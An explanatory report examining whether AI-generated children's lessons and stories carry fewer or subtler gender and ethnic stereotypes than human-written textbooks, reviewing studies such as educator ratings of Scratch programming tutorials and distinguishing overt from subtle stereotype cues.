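# Subtle and overt stereotypes in AI-generated and human-written learning materials

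## Stereotypes in learning materials and the argument about generated text

Children's learning materials often contain stereotypes, such as girls who cook and boys who repair things. Researchers have documented these in human-written books for decades. In the last few years, teachers and parents have started using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write lessons and stories. The stereotypes in this newer material often look milder. Some researchers suspect that the remaining stereotypes are harder to see and may affect children without anyone realising it, but the newer material may also simply be less stereotyped.

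Two invented exercises show what is at issue. Both are division problems for eight-year-olds, and both have the answer 4.

> Boys are good with machines, so Tom repairs the bicycles while his sister Anna makes lunch. Anna has 24 sandwiches and 6 plates. How many sandwiches go on each plate?

> Leo and Maya are on the school robotics team. Leo works out why the robot keeps turning left. Maya notices that a new teammate is nervous, and she shares out her crackers so that he feels welcome. She has 24 crackers for 6 people. How many does each person get?

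Most teachers today would cross out the opening of the bicycle exercise. The robotics exercise would pass in most classrooms, and perhaps it should. Maya is on the team, she is kind and observant, and no sentence suggests that girls can't fix robots. Still, the boy does the engineering and the girl looks after people's feelings. One such exercise proves very little, since each task has to go to some character. But if forty worksheets in a row gave the repair to a boy and the comforting to a girl, a child would see the same division of labour forty times, even though no worksheet stated it.

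### Stereotypes and cues

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a social group are like, can do or should do, such as the belief that boys are good with machines or that girls should be tidy. Graßl, Fein and Fraser (2025) define stereotypes in nearly the same way in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes in Scratch Programming Tutorials*, as beliefs about a group's characteristics, attributes and behaviour.

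A stereotype is a belief that a person holds, and a worksheet can contain cues to it. A cue is anything in a text or picture that can call up a stereotype in a reader who already holds it, or teach it to a reader who doesn't. It can be a word, a role or a colour. Graßl and colleagues identify characters, story themes, colour choices and types of activity as sources of cues in programming lessons for children. An absence can also be a cue. For example, a science book that features thirty scientists, none of them women, contains a cue even if every sentence in it is unobjectionable.

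An overt cue is one that an ordinary reader can recognise as stereotyped from a single text, like the opening of the bicycle exercise. A subtle cue seems normal, either because its wording looks harmless or because the stereotype is visible only when someone compares many texts.

The distinction between stereotypes and cues matters when reading the research. A researcher can count cues in a thousand stories without studying any children, but finding out whether those cues changed what any child believes takes a different and much slower kind of study.

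One common way to measure a difference as slight as the one between Leo and Maya is to score texts on two groups of traits, agency and communion. Agency covers ambition and assertiveness, and communion covers warmth and care for others. "Priya was determined to win the debate, and she argued until the judges agreed" is high in agency. "Priya saw that Sam was upset after the debate and went to sit with him" is high in communion. Both sentences flatter Priya, so scoring these traits can reveal a lopsided portrayal even when every character is admirable. The familiar gender stereotype gives agency to boys and men and communion to girls and women. To test for it, researchers score many texts and check whether the averages for male and female characters differ.

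### How a language model comes to write a lesson

A language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, it processes an enormous collection of human writing, which includes textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the human author actually wrote more probable. To write a worksheet, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

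This procedure does not separate facts from writers' habits. Suppose "the nurse picked up her bag" is nine times as common in the training collection as "the nurse picked up his bag". A model that predicts well will then favour "her", and its stories about nurses will mostly be about women. Names carry associations in the same way. Delikoura and colleagues cite evidence that models gave more confident or positive assessments when prompts (the instructions a user types) contained male-associated names than when equivalent prompts contained female-associated names.

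A model that has only been through this first stage would make a poor teaching aid. It might answer a request for a worksheet with a list of further requests, and it could also produce insults. Developers therefore train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "post-training" for techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks. Post-training trains a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid offensive output. Typically, people or other models grade sample answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer that earned high grades more likely.

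Post-training probably affects how a model portrays boys and girls, though outsiders can rarely check. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models for short stories about talking animals. How often the animal was male or female varied between models, even between models from the same company. The researchers take this as a sign that post-training plays a part, but acknowledge that the models may also differ in their design or pretraining text.

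Generated material is text for teaching or for children that a language model wrote, even if someone edits it later. Human-written material is the textbooks, tutorials and stories that people wrote without a model. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a teacher may ask a model for a worksheet, keep the sums and rewrite the characters.

### Who uses generated lessons and stories

Most American teachers have now used AI for their work, mainly to make materials. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 schoolteachers in April and May, 62 percent said that they had used AI as teachers. Of those, 69 percent (roughly 43 percent of all teachers) had created study guides, quizzes or classroom materials, and 52 percent (roughly 32 percent of all teachers) had written or planned lessons. The share of teachers using AI at least a little was 34 percent in 2023 and 32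 percent in 2024, then rose to 61 percent in 2025, according to Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (2026).

The pattern looks similar in Britain, where the National Literacy Trust, a charity, found that the share of teachers who had used AI rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 58 percent in 2025. Nearly three in five of those who used it at least monthly had made lesson resources with it. The Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal* (2026) lists lesson planning (61 percent), writing reports (55 percent) and creating images (55 percent) as the most common uses in primary schools. Image creation is relevant here because pictures can carry stereotyped cues as easily as words can.

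Most teachers still make little use of AI. In the Ipsos poll, 44 percent said they did not use it for planning or other preparation on any day in an average week, and only 8 percent did so every day. Use during lessons is rarer, with 74 percent reporting zero days a week. A child will therefore often receive generated material on an ordinary sheet of paper, without seeing a chatbot or having any particular reason to wonder who wrote it.

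Schools have given teachers little direction about any of this. Malek Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers from February and March 2026. Only 18 percent had received formal guidance on AI for any of ten tasks, and 34 percent had received no guidance at all. K-12 Dive reported from the same survey that just under half had received none on creating assignments and other class materials. A school's guidance on AI need not mention stereotypes, so presumably even fewer teachers have been told what stereotypes to look for.

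The figures for parents are much weaker. *AI and Parenting*, from the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's, reports that 81 percent of 1,004 American parents surveyed in April 2026 had used AI for some parenting task, from finding medical information to planning meals. The five uses it lists do not include stories. The closest to learning materials are homework or academic support (42 percent) and activities or crafts (37 percent). In an undated YouGov survey, 27 percent of American fathers and 19 percent of mothers said they would be likely to try an AI tool for reading bedtime stories, but the question measured willingness rather than use, and it was about reading stories aloud, not writing them. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many children hear generated stories at home.

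The tools fall into three rough groups. One is general chatbots, which can write lessons as well as other kinds of text. A spokeswoman for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Good Morning America that parents use it to co-write bedtime stories tailored to their children's favourite animals, though she is not a neutral source.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, describes AI teacher assistants as tools built specifically for classroom use that help with lesson planning, grading, communication and administration. In the Ipsos poll, 44 percent of teachers said their school provides them with AI software, which may include general chatbots as well as teacher assistants.

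Story makers produce finished picture books. Google's *Use Gemini to create illustrated storybooks* (2025) announced a feature that turns a prompt into a ten-page illustrated book with narration. In Google's example, a parent uploads a résumé and a photo and asks for a book explaining the parent's career to daughters aged two and four. According to Finkley and colleagues, parents now read such books to their children. *Suck at bedtime stories?* (Vivek, 2026) describes StoryKit, a similar app that Meta is testing, in which a parent selects a child, a toy, a setting or a lesson and receives a story with pictures, narration and music. The app is still a limited pilot in a few countries, according to *Meta tests StoryKit AI App for personalised children’s bedtime stories* (Jha, 2026).

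Stereotypes are harder to notice across a story maker's output than in a textbook. A textbook passes through editors and then through thousands of classrooms, so if all its engineers are men, somebody will eventually complain. A personalised bedtime story may have an audience of one family, who will never know if another family got a story with the same cast in the same roles.

### The argument in four premises

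Several groups worry that AI educational tools can influence students in ways that are hard to notice. Common Sense Media, which tested a number of AI teacher assistants, calls them "invisible influencers" on what students learn. Delikoura and colleagues write that biases in educational tools can subtly shape students' self-perception and motivation to learn. Graßl and colleagues raise the most specific concern. They had educators rate programming tutorials for children, some from established websites and some generated by a model. The generated tutorials looked less stereotyped, but the researchers suggest that the stereotypes they did contain are "more nuanced and potentially harder to detect" and could influence young learners without teachers or students recognising it.

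Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Generated materials show fewer overt stereotypes than human-written ones.
2. Generated materials still carry stereotypes in subtle form.
3. Teachers and learners notice subtle stereotypes less often than overt ones.
4. Stereotypes that nobody notices still shape young learners.

Conclusion: generated materials can do harm that nobody recognises.

Graßl and colleagues present this as a possibility. They did not try the tutorials in a classroom or ask children about them, and they name both as future work. Their ratings are relevant to the first premise and to some extent the second, but the other two need support from other sources.

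The conclusion depends on premises 2, 3 and 4, and would follow from them even if generated worksheets had as many overt stereotypes as textbooks. Premise 1 explains why people might stop checking for stereotypes, since a teacher who finds nothing offensive in twenty generated worksheets may only skim the twenty-first. But premise 1 also counts in favour of generated material, because a worksheet without overt stereotypes is better, other things being equal.

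The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Human-written materials contain subtle cues too, and the robotics exercise could have come from any recent textbook. A school choosing between a textbook and a chatbot wants to know which does more harm, and the four premises do not establish which. The argument would also need to show that generated materials contain more subtle cues than human-written ones, or that a subtle cue does more damage than an overt one, perhaps because no adult corrects it. Either could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

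A simpler explanation is that generated materials are less stereotyped overall. Low ratings from educators fit this explanation as well as they fit the worry, since a tutorial can score low because it has few stereotypes or because its stereotypes are harder to notice. Graßl and colleagues lean towards the simpler explanation in places, concluding that language models have shown potential for helping educators create tutorials free of gender bias.

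Counting subtle cues in both kinds of material with the same method would do much to decide between these readings. If generated stories and lessons have fewer subtle cues as well as fewer overt ones, the simpler explanation holds and the worry is limited to whatever cues remain. If they have as many or more, the argument depends on its third and fourth premises, which counting can't test. Testing those requires watching teachers and children read the materials and finding out what the children believe afterwards.

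## What makes a stereotype cue overt or subtle

Psychologists and sociologists distinguished open from less open sexism and racism decades before people used chatbots to write learning materials. Researchers who study generated text have borrowed their terms, sometimes treating "subtle", "covert" and "implicit" as synonyms. The terms have different meanings, and the differences affect what a study of lessons or stories can show.

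### Covert and subtle

*Understanding Subtle Sexism* (Swim, Mallett and Stangor, 2004) summarises three kinds of sexism distinguished by the sociologists Nijole Benokraitis and Joe Feagin. Blatant sexism is obviously unequal and unfair treatment of women. Covert sexism is unfair treatment that people recognise as unfair and deliberately hide. Subtle sexism is unfair treatment that many people fail to recognise because it seems normal.

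Sexism in a school robotics club is blatant if the head teacher announces that girls can't join. It is covert if he invites everyone to apply but quietly throws away the girls' forms. It is subtle if the club always meets during choir practice, which most of the girls attend, and nobody has ever thought about the clash.

"Covert" suggests that someone is hiding something, though not everyone distinguishes it from "subtle". Swim and Cohen (1997), in *Overt, Covert, and Subtle Sexism*, put clandestine sexism and sexism that people overlook as normal into a single category, "covert or subtle". That may do little harm in their comparison of two attitude questionnaires, but it works badly for teaching materials. A reader can't tell from a worksheet whether its author was hiding anything, and if a language model wrote it, there may have been no intention. It makes more sense to classify cues by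 how they look to a reader. The bicycle exercise is then overt even if its author meant it as a joke, and the robotics exercise is subtle even if its author assigned the roles out of spite.

Research on ethnic prejudice distinguishes blatant from subtle prejudice. Pettigrew and Meertens (1995), in *Subtle and Blatant Prejudice in Western Europe*, describe blatant prejudice as "hot, close and direct" and subtle prejudice as "cool, distant and indirect". They wrote a ten-item questionnaire for each, using data from seven national samples. *Discriminatory, yet socially accepted?* (Stanke, Kuper and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both. A person who would mind having a suitably qualified Muslim boss shows blatant prejudice. A person who thinks that Muslims in Germany teach their children the wrong values and skills for success there shows subtle prejudice, because they reject Muslims indirectly,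 through a claim about culture.

Psychologists disagree about whether blatant and subtle prejudice are two attitudes or one. Coenders and colleagues (2001), in *Blatant and subtle prejudice*, reanalysed the original data and doubted that the two could be told apart. Pettigrew and Meertens (2001) replied with *In defense of the subtle prejudice concept*, and Stanke and colleagues describe the later evidence as mixed.

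That dispute is about the people who fill in the questionnaires. Sorting texts only requires that readers recognise some statements as prejudiced more readily than others. Fetz and Kroh (2021) found that they do in *Prejudice in Disguise*, which asked 895 people in Germany to rate how xenophobic various prejudiced statements were, and varied the topic, the wording and the group. The statements rated least xenophobic were about culture rather than security or the economy, implied that the group could change, and targeted Muslims rather than Turks. They also cite earlier research in which people recognised negative statements as prejudiced more readily than positive ones.

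Subtlety also depends on the reader. Stanke and colleagues surveyed people who could be targets of such remarks. Respondents rated the subtle statements as less discriminatory than the blatant ones, but still above the midpoint of the scale. Those who had often met such remarks saw little difference between the two. The "ordinary reader" in the definition of an overt cue is therefore a simplification, because a stereotype that most of a class doesn't notice can be obvious to the child it is about.

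### Compliments as stereotypes

A stereotype doesn't have to be an insult. *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1996) distinguishes hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, from benevolent sexism, which feels positive to the person who holds it. The questionnaire, which UC San Diego reproduces, asks people how strongly they agree with statements such as "Every man ought to have a woman he adores." People who score higher on benevolent sexism also tend to score higher on hostile sexism. *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997) argues that both attitudes serve to justify traditional gender roles. For example, a man may vote for a male candidate because he thinks women are too pure for politics or because he thinks they are too stupid for it.

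Benevolent stereotypes exist about men too, and Glick and Fiske wrote a second inventory to measure them. An example in a children's story might be the father who always knows how to fix the car.

Benevolent cues are often subtle, but not always. "Girls are naturally kinder than boys" is a compliment, but it is overt because most teachers would recognise it as a stereotype on first reading. An unflattering cue can also be subtle. If the new boy from abroad is always the one who forgets the rules in twenty different stories, each story may look harmless on its own. Still, praise probably helps a cue pass unnoticed, because people are quicker to see prejudice in negative statements.

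### Implicit minds and implicit tests

"Implicit" describes a mind or a test that probes one. *Prejudice and Discrimination*, an open textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, describes implicit attitudes as unconscious and automatic, and explicit attitudes as conscious and deliberate. A sentence on a worksheet has no mind, so it can be subtle without being implicit. Fetz and Kroh also separate the two, since the statements they tested were subtle but of a kind that people make knowingly.

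The word is harder to apply to language models. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test for unconscious associations, for GPT-4. They gave it fourteen words and told it to pair each one with either "Rebecca" or "John". In nine of ten trials, it paired Rebecca with all seven family words and John with all seven career words.

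A list that pairs "wedding" with Rebecca and "salary" with John is about as overt as a cue can be, though Lim and Pérez-Ortiz call the pattern an implicit bias in a model they otherwise describe as explicitly unbiased. When they asked GPT-4 why it had sorted the words that way, its answer described the pattern as "somewhat stereotypical". The test reveals an association in the model, but finding out whether the same model writes stories with overt cues, subtle cues or none requires reading the stories.

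### Forms that subtle cues take

*How stereotypes are shared through language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019) organises decades of research on wording and stereotypes into the Social Categories and Stereotypes Communication framework. The framework separates labels, which are what people call a group or its members, from descriptions, which are what people tell each other about them. Either can be biased in its content or grammar. According to the framework, biased language strengthens the beliefs that the group is a real unit, that its members have certain traits, and that those traits are part of their nature. People who hold these beliefs then use the same kind of language again, which passes the stereotype on.

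The clearest stereotype cues are statements about whole groups, such as "Girls love stickers, so Nadia decorates the poster." Linguists call these statements generics. A single exception makes "All boys play with trucks" false, but exceptions don't disprove "Boys play with trucks." A generic also makes a claim that nobody can observe or draw. A picture can show ten boys with trucks, but it takes language to make the claim about boys in general. Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, treats generalising across people, situations or time as the central mechanism of stereotyping in language. "Mia cried at the airport" describes one event, "Mia is a crybaby" generalises across situations and time, and "Girls cry easily" generalises across people as well.

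Generics can be overt or subtle depending on what they claim. "Boys are good with machines" is a generic that most teachers would cross out of the bicycle exercise. The line about stickers has the same grammar, but teachers would often leave it in. Experiments suggest that generics affect how young children think about a group, so even the harmless-looking ones deserve attention. However, Fetz and Kroh found that readers judged statements more xenophobic when the wording made a group's faults sound fixed and natural. If that carries over to children's materials, wording that makes a trait seem most permanent is also easier to catch.

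Nouns have a weaker version of the same effect. Beukeboom and Burgers describe research in which people expected Kevin's behaviour to be more lasting when they read that he "is a traditionalist" than when they read that he "is traditional".

Another form of cue marks one group as the exception, as in "The lady engineer repaired the pump." People mention a person's sex when it isn't what they expect for the job, so "female surgeon" and "male nurse" are common phrases and "male surgeon" is not. Beukeboom and Burgers explain that such labels put the exceptions in a separate subcategory, so the general belief survives. A writer trying to oppose a stereotype can also do this. "Even girls can be pilots" is encouraging, but it also implies that pilots are not usually girls, an idea that may be new to a child.

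A flattering description, such as "Rosa always knew how to make people feel better," can be a cue when materials repeatedly describe the same group that way. Beukeboom and Burgers cite studies of American sports commentary in which announcers more often praised the athleticism of Black players and the intelligence and character of White players. Many of these compliments were presumably true of the individual players.

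Roles in the plot work similarly. In "Ben cracked the code while Lily held the torch", Ben acts and Lily helps. In the stories that Lim and Pérez-Ortiz generated, girls and women often had a mentor to guide them, while male characters more often managed alone. They read the stories for themes and report no counts, so the stories illustrate this kind of cue but don't show how common it is.

Erasure means leaving a group out, as when a picture book called *People in Our Town* includes a baker, a vet and a bus driver but nobody over sixty. It can happen even in a story without human characters, if every fox and badger in the forest is a "he".

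Superficial diversity includes a group but gives it nothing to do, as in "Captain Jack set off with his crew, Aisha, Wei and Sofia. Jack steered, Jack found the comet, and everyone cheered." Myra and David Sadker, two American education researchers, included "cosmetic bias" in their list of biases in teaching materials, meaning an appearance of fairness that the content doesn't match. One example would be a science textbook with a girl in a lab coat on the cover and hardly any women in its chapters. Graßl and colleagues saw something similar when they told a model to make programming tutorials gender-inclusive. Most of the results paired one girl with one boy and added a "neutral" character such as a robot or a parrot. The researchers object that equal numbers do not guarantee a variety of roles, interests or abilities.

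### Faint cues and patterns across texts

"The lady engineer repaired the pump" contains a faint cue, the word "lady", which a careful reader can identify and an editor can delete. The sentence about Ben and Lily has no such word. As with Leo and Maya, any stereotype lies in a pattern across texts.

PsyPost's *Daily acts of sexism go unnoticed by men and women* reports on research by the psychologists Julia Becker and Janet Swim, who write of "subtle, aggregate forms of sexism". One example is calling women "girls" without calling men "boys". A person who listens only to what women are called cannot notice this, because it shows only in comparison with what men are called. Beukeboom and Burgers define linguistic bias as a "systematic asymmetry in language choice", which also involves comparison. By "systematic" they mean a general pattern rather than one speaker's odd phrase.

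Erasure and superficial diversity can be either type, depending on the length of the text. A single story with one scientist can't show that women are missing from science, but a book with thirty scientists is large enough to count as a collection by itself.

Teachers need different remedies for the two types. Careful reading helps with faint cues, but it does very little against a pattern across texts, because a single worksheet may contain no cue at all.

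### Four hard cases

A girl who likes flowers in a single story is at most a faint stereotype cue. Graßl and colleagues describe a tutorial, generated with instructions to be inclusive, in which Ellie happily waters dry flowers, Sam organises a book exchange, and a dog and a robot help with recycling and technology. Educators rated how far each tutorial's themes went beyond stereotypical interests, on a five-point scale where higher meant more stereotyped. This one scored 3.0, against 1.6 for the version without those instructions. The researchers think Ellie's gardening may be part of the reason. Yet all six educators judged the tutorial gender-inclusive overall, which seems right. Flowers can call up a stereotype about girls, but many girls do like flowers, and a rule against showing this would not be a good way to respect girls.

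A set of ten stories in which nine girls like flowers looks much worse than a single such story, but the count means little without a comparison to ten stories about boys. If nine of the ten boys like flowers too, the class may be studying plants. If only one boy does, then nine of the ten children who like flowers are girls. If the writer had given the interest to ten of the twenty children without regard to gender, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur in about one in 900 such sets. A split of six to four or wider would occur in about two-thirds of them, so it would not be evidence of a stereotype.

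A reliable difference is not necessarily a stereotype. If girls in a model's stories wore green socks more often than boys, the pattern would match no existing belief about girls, though it could in principle teach a new one. Researchers mostly look for differences that match beliefs people already hold.

The word "soulful" is harder to classify as subtle or overt. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz asked GPT-4 for ten words to describe various people, including Rebecca, "an African woman in technology". The title of their article applies "rhythmic" and "soulful" to African women, but the results section links the words to African-American names, so it isn't clear which prompts produced them. Either way, the words have little to do with working in technology. "Soulful" would be an unremarkable description of a singer the writer had heard, but when the writer knows only a software engineer's name, job and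 origin, the word almost certainly comes from her origin. Beukeboom and Burgers say discrimination starts when people treat or describe someone by associations with a category and ignore what they know about the person. Many readers would recognise the cue in a single text, particularly if they had received the same compliment, so it falls near the border between subtle and overt.

Graßl and colleagues observe that the supposedly neutral robots in generated tutorials often seem male in language and behaviour. One educator asked why the helper "so often has to be a 'friendly robot'". Suppose a robot called Bolt shouts, "Awesome! Let's smash this level!" A reader who thinks this sounds like a boy has to assume that boys talk like that and girls don't, which is itself a stereotype. A researcher who labels Bolt male on this evidence may be measuring her own expectations. A "he" in the text would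 be better evidence, and so would the answers of a class of children asked whether Bolt is a boy or a girl. If most of them answered "a boy", the line would be a subtle cue. If the helpers who understood technology nearly always sounded like boys, that would also be a pattern across texts, even in stories with equal numbers of girls and boys.

### When a difference reflects real preferences

One objection to nearly all of these cases is that they may reflect real differences in taste. Girls in stories may like flowers more than boys do because real girls do too. Graßl and colleagues cite research finding that, on average, boys enjoy adventure and frightening scenes more, while girls prefer romantic stories. When children can choose colours in textbooks and animations, boys choose blue and girls pink. Their checklist for tutorials also includes whether the visual design takes the preferences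 of different groups into account. A writer who gives a girl a story about flowers may therefore be trying to please her.

A child's gender is weak evidence of what that child enjoys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of girls and 40 percent of boys like stories about flowers. A writer who knows only each child's gender, and wants to please as many children as possible, will give flowers to every girl and to no boy. This is the best available guess, but it is wrong for four children in ten. It also turns a gap of 20 percentage points between real girls and boys into a gap of 100 points between those in the stories. A child who learned about other children from these stories would greatly overestimate how much girls and boys differ in what they like.

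The materials can also shape preferences. Graßl and colleagues point to research that treats media as one source from which children learn social roles and tastes. If so, some of the girls who choose pink do so partly because of earlier books and films. Whatever the size of that effect, a publisher can't use the preference as a complete defence of the books.

Not every difference is a fault. If a parent writes that Mia loves flowers, she should get a story about flowers. A difference is suspicious when the writer had no such information, or had it and ignored it. Matched prompts can separate the two cases. A researcher asks for a story about Mia, who loves robots, and then for one about Leo, who loves robots, and changes nothing else. If Leo keeps building robots while Mia keeps decorating them, the preference can't be the cause, because it was the same in both requests.

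People still disagree about the right standard. Some would want girls and boys in stories to like flowers equally often, while others would accept the 60 and 40 percent found in real life. Graßl and colleagues say the harm comes from "systematic overrepresentation", and want to widen the range of characters without removing the girls who like clothes or the boys who like competition. A gap much larger than the one between real children fails both standards, so it can count as stereotyped under either. Whether a smaller gap counts as stereotyped depends on values, and a study that reports one should state which standard it used.

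Preferences explain even less about the roles characters play once they share an interest. Maya, in the robotics exercise, has already joined the team. If many such exercises consistently gave the repairs to boys and the crackers to girls, saying that fewer girls than boys like robots would not explain the pattern.

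## Whether generated materials show fewer overt stereotypes

The first premise compares generated materials with human-written ones, so whether it holds depends as much on the textbooks chosen as on the models. A chatbot's worksheet can seem progressive compared with a 1970s school reader but ordinary compared with a textbook published last year.

### What textbooks contain

In *Separation of Church and State Curricula?*, Adukia and Harrison (2026) used software to analyse the text and pictures of 261 American elementary-school textbooks from 1980 to 2022, covering reading, science and social studies. Some came from public schools in Texas and California, and others from conservative Christian publishers that supply private schools and home-schooling families. The Christian books had fewer female characters, and their characters were generally lighter-skinned. In all the collections, girls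 and women appeared in more positive settings than boys and men but in less active and less powerful ones, a pattern that resembles benevolent sexism.

Fruehwirth and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Representation in HEED and STEM Occupations*, examined 820 German maths and language textbooks from 1960 to 2017. The female share of the people mentioned rose from 0.0 to 9.1 percent in science, technology, engineering and maths jobs, and from 12.2 to 23.1 percent in health care, early education and domestic work. After a government resolution on gender equity in 1986, female representation rose in the language textbooks and fell in the maths textbooks. In the maths textbooks, women made up 1.4 percent of the people with technical jobs at the start of the period and 1.0 percent at the end.

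These figures under-represent women even compared with the real labour market. Women hold about 17 percent of technical jobs in Germany and 77 percent of jobs in health and social work. A textbook that matched the labour market would show mostly female nurses and carers, but most of the carers in these books are men. That reverses the stereotype of women as carers and is closer to erasure, since women are missing from most kinds of work in the books. German grammar may explain part of the gap, because a masculine plural such as "Ärzte" (doctors) can also refer to a mixed group.

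Smaller and broader studies found similar patterns. Fruehwirth and colleagues describe an analysis of nine current textbooks from five European countries, in which 22 percent of the characters with a job were female. The men had 35 kinds of job and the women 20. Adukia and Harrison cite a study of 1,255 English-language textbooks from 34 countries, which found that the books tended to show women in stereotyped roles. De Wit, Hermans and colleagues (2024), in *Gender, Social Interactions and Interests of Characters*, looked at ten popular programming books for children and found more male than female characters in nine of them. Nearly half of the characters were alone in their pictures, which fits the stereotype that programmers are unsociable.

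Most of these findings are patterns across texts, which a reader of a single page wouldn't notice. Stereotypes in older books were probably easier to spot. In 1972, researchers analysed 18 picture books for preschool children and found 261 pictures of men and 23 of women, and no woman had a job. But the first premise is about how many cues an ordinary reader would recognise, and establishing that requires showing the materials to readers rather than counting characters.

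### How educators rated the Scratch tutorials

Graßl and colleagues compared human-written and AI-generated tutorials for Scratch, a programming language in which children build games and animations by joining blocks of code. The 73 human-written tutorials were all the starter projects from the official Scratch website and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity, except for two with broken links. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, wrote 16 more. The researchers prompted it twice for each of eight topics from the Scratch website, such as games, music and stories. The first prompt only requested a project, while the second also asked for it to be gender-inclusive and listed the criteria that raters would later use.

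The criteria are 18 statements in four groups:

| Group | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 5 | Female characters solve problems and lead |
| Content | 7 | The project contains no sexist language |
| Instructions | 2 | Children can change parts to suit their taste |
| Programming concepts | 4 | The project is simple enough for beginners |

Raters marked each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so a higher mark means a more stereotyped tutorial. A tutorial's score is the average of all its marks. Each rater also judged whether the tutorial overall was for boys, for girls or gender-inclusive.

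Six computing education researchers and students, all from Germany, rated the human-written tutorials. They judged 14 of the 73 (19.2 percent) to be stereotyped, nine aimed at girls and five at boys. The average score was 2.17.

The highest score, 2.9, went to Dress Up Tera, in which children choose clothes and accessories for a character. The highest score among the tutorials aimed at boys was 2.8, for Clone Wars, in which a spaceship shoots at a bat. Other tutorials aimed at girls included a ballerina whose tutu keeps changing, a pink food truck, and a story in which three girls mainly talk to each other. Some of these stereotypes are obvious, but others are more debatable. The raters thought that a scene in which dinosaurs turn into other dinosaurs was for boys, which may reflect what adults expect boys to like more than the content of the scene.

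The tutorials differed in content as well as appearance. Dress Up Tera would work without any loops or conditions, and one of the other tutorials aimed at girls used only simple sequences of commands. The tutorials aimed at boys tended to be more complex. A girl who picked the projects that seemed meant for her would therefore learn less programming, and neither she nor her teacher could tell this from any single tutorial.

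A second group of six educators, from Germany, Britain and Canada, rated the 16 generated projects. The scores ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 and averaged about 1.6. That average roughly equals the best (lowest) score of any human-written tutorial, which was 1.6 for a painting program called Paint Box. Six of the generated projects scored lower. Most of the raters judged every generated project to be gender-inclusive, and most would use them in class with few or no changes.

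Asking for inclusive projects made almost no difference. The inclusive and plain versions both averaged about 1.6 (p = 0.89), and chance alone would usually produce a gap at least as large. With only eight projects of each kind, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

The plain requests often led to projects without any people in them. For the art topic, GPT-4.1 proposed a program for drawing stars and other colourful shapes with the mouse, which scored 1.3. The inclusive version scored 1.7 and added Ada, a brightly dressed girl with a paintbrush, Jay, a boy with a spray can, and Quark, a friendly robot. The researchers suspect that giving traditional painting to the girl and spray-painting to the boy contributed to the higher score. A similar change raised the music project's score from 1.3 to 1.6. Each added character needed clothes and something to do, and these could be stereotyped.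 The three human-written tutorials with the lowest scores had no humanlike characters either.

Asking for an inclusive version did help where the plain version had a character in a poor role. In the plain project on community and kindness, a Black girl called Avery sits on a park bench and smiles when the user picks up litter. The inclusive version gave its characters more to do and had a better overall score (1.6 instead of 1.9), even though the girl with the watering can counted against it.

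GPT-4.1 also generated a project called Decorate your Robot, which has almost the same activity as Dress Up Tera but with a robot in place of the girl. Graßl and colleagues present it as an example of keeping an activity while removing the stereotype. One educator would not use it, and thought that mixing stereotypes about girls and boys might produce something that appealed to neither.

### GPT-4.1 as a judge of stereotypes

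Graßl and colleagues tested whether a model that writes such tutorials can also recognise stereotyped ones. They gave GPT-4.1 the code, description and images of all 73 human-written tutorials and asked it five times whether each was for boys, for girls or inclusive.

The model flagged two tutorials. One was the ballerina, which was among the 14 that the human raters had flagged. The other was a game about finding one character in a crowd, which the human raters considered inclusive. When the researchers added the 18 criteria, the model flagged none, and its average score for the tutorials was 1.48, below the human average of 2.17. It judged Dress Up Tera inclusive because the character had no obviously male or female features, such as eyelashes, and the clothes seemed neutral.

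The researchers suspect that the model recognised the characters in the pictures but did not work out what the finished program asks a child to do. They also suggest that it had learned much more from general writing about inclusion, which helps with describing a new project, than from complete Scratch programs. If they are right, the generated projects had low scores because GPT-4.1 had learned to write descriptions that sound inclusive, not because it could find stereotypes and remove them, and it could still find no problem with a dressing-up game. Newer models may do better, but a teacher who asks a chatbot to check a worksheet it wrote shouldn't take "no stereotypes found" as strong evidence.

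### Fewer stereotypes or subtler ones

The average mark on a single statement reached 5 for some human-written tutorials but stayed at about 3.3 or below for the generated ones. Graßl and colleagues infer from this that the stereotypes in generated tutorials are subtler. Low marks are good evidence that a tutorial has few overt cues, but they don't indicate how many subtle cues it has.

Differences between the raters provide better evidence. Among those who rated the generated projects, two women with experience in analysing stereotypes noticed more nuanced cues than the other four, who mostly noticed explicit ones. So the generated projects probably contained cues that most educators would miss. However, two women also noticed more implicit stereotypes in the human-written tutorials than the other raters, who concentrated on colours and obvious storylines. Both kinds of material seem to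 contain subtle cues, but the researchers don't report which contains more.

The existing ratings could probably show whether expert readers see as large a gap between human-written and generated tutorials as other readers do. Two women rated both sets, and they were apparently the more sensitive raters in each, so their ratings could be compared separately. A smaller gap in their ratings would support the worry about subtle stereotypes, while a gap of the same size would suggest that the generated tutorials are less stereotyped.

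Agreement among the raters somewhat supports the simpler explanation. If the generated projects were full of cues that only experts notice, the experts and the other raters should have disagreed about them more. But agreement was higher for the generated projects than for the human-written tutorials, both on the overall verdict (0.881 against 0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on the individual statements (0.567 against 0.314). This evidence is weak because the experts may also have missed some cues and the groups of raters differed.

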